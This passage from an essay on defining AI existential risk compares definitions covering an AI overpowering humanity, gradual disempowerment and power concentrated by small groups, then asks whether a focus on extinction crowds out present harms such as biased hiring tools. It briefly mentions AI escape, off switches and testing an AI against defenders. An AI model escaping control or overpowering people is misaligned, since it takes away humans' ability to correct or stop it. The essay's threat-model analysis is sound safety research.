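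The table compares the original definition with two versions that drop "will" and count collections of AI systems.

| Case | Original definition | Nobody can stop or undo the effects | Nobody can stop or undo people's loss of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | No | Yes, once people can't reverse it | Yes, once people can't reverse it |
| Small harms followed by a shock | No | Yes, if the collapse is permanent | Yes, if the collapse is permanent |
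| Ten officials with a robot army they can stop | No | No | No |
| An AI with effects like climate change | No | Yes, if some effects are permanent | Only if it ruins civilisation for good |
| An AI as hard to give up as electricity | No | Arguably yes | No, if people still decide how to use it |

The version in the last column does best, but it requires someone to decide which kinds of influence matter. It is also harder to test, because engineers can put one AI in a sealed network but can't do this with an economy.

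No version of the definition in the table includes the ten officials, because they can always stop their robots. To include them, the definition would have to depend on whether everyone outside the group in charge could stop the AI. It would still exclude most ordinary dictatorships, since a dictator usually rules one country and eventually dies or loses power. But it would then be about what some people can do to others with AI, rather than what an AI can do to people.

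It seems better to keep the narrow definition and name the other dangers separately, because they require different evidence and different remedies. Testing an AI against defenders gives some evidence about whether it could overpower humanity, but none about whether wages are disappearing. An off switch is useful against an AI that tries to escape, but it makes the ten officials more secure.

The main objection to a narrow definition is that people may treat everything outside it as safe. Every year, a regulator could correctly certify that no AI system could overpower humanity, while humanity lost its influence anyway. So the narrow definition is acceptable only if somebody is also responsible for watching the other dangers. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* treats gradual disempowerment mainly as a useful way of looking at misalignment and concentrated power. On that view, the list of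 other dangers would be shorter, but concentrated power would still need its own place on it.

### Whether extreme dangers crowd out present ones

Another complaint is that defining danger by its most extreme form draws attention away from harms AI is already doing. Kasirzadeh describes how researchers came to sort risks into "existential" and "social" ones but did little to study how the two are related. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who had left Google to speak openly about existential risk, told CNN that the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru's concerns were different from his and were not "existentially serious".

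The overpowering definition makes the same division. Under it, the biased hiring tool is not an existential danger, which a busy minister could easily take to mean that it is not a danger at all. Whether the definition draws attention away from bias depends on whose attention we mean. A newspaper reader can worry about both extinction and discrimination, and may even worry more about discrimination after reading that AI is dangerous in general. But a regulator with ten inspectors who assigns some of them to existential danger has fewer left to look for bias. Survey experiments can test how readers' concern changes, but their results wouldn't show what happens to inspectors, research grants or time in parliament.

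Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis could reconcile the two sides. If fake videos and intrusive surveillance make society less able to survive a shock, then working on those problems also reduces existential risk.

But this argument shouldn't be the only reason to deal with present harms. A hiring tool that unfairly denies thousands of women a job is worth fixing even if it doesn't make the collapse of civilisation more likely. If campaigners could get help for those women only by calling the tool an existential risk, they would have a strong incentive to exaggerate, and people who noticed might stop listening to them about the harm to the women too.
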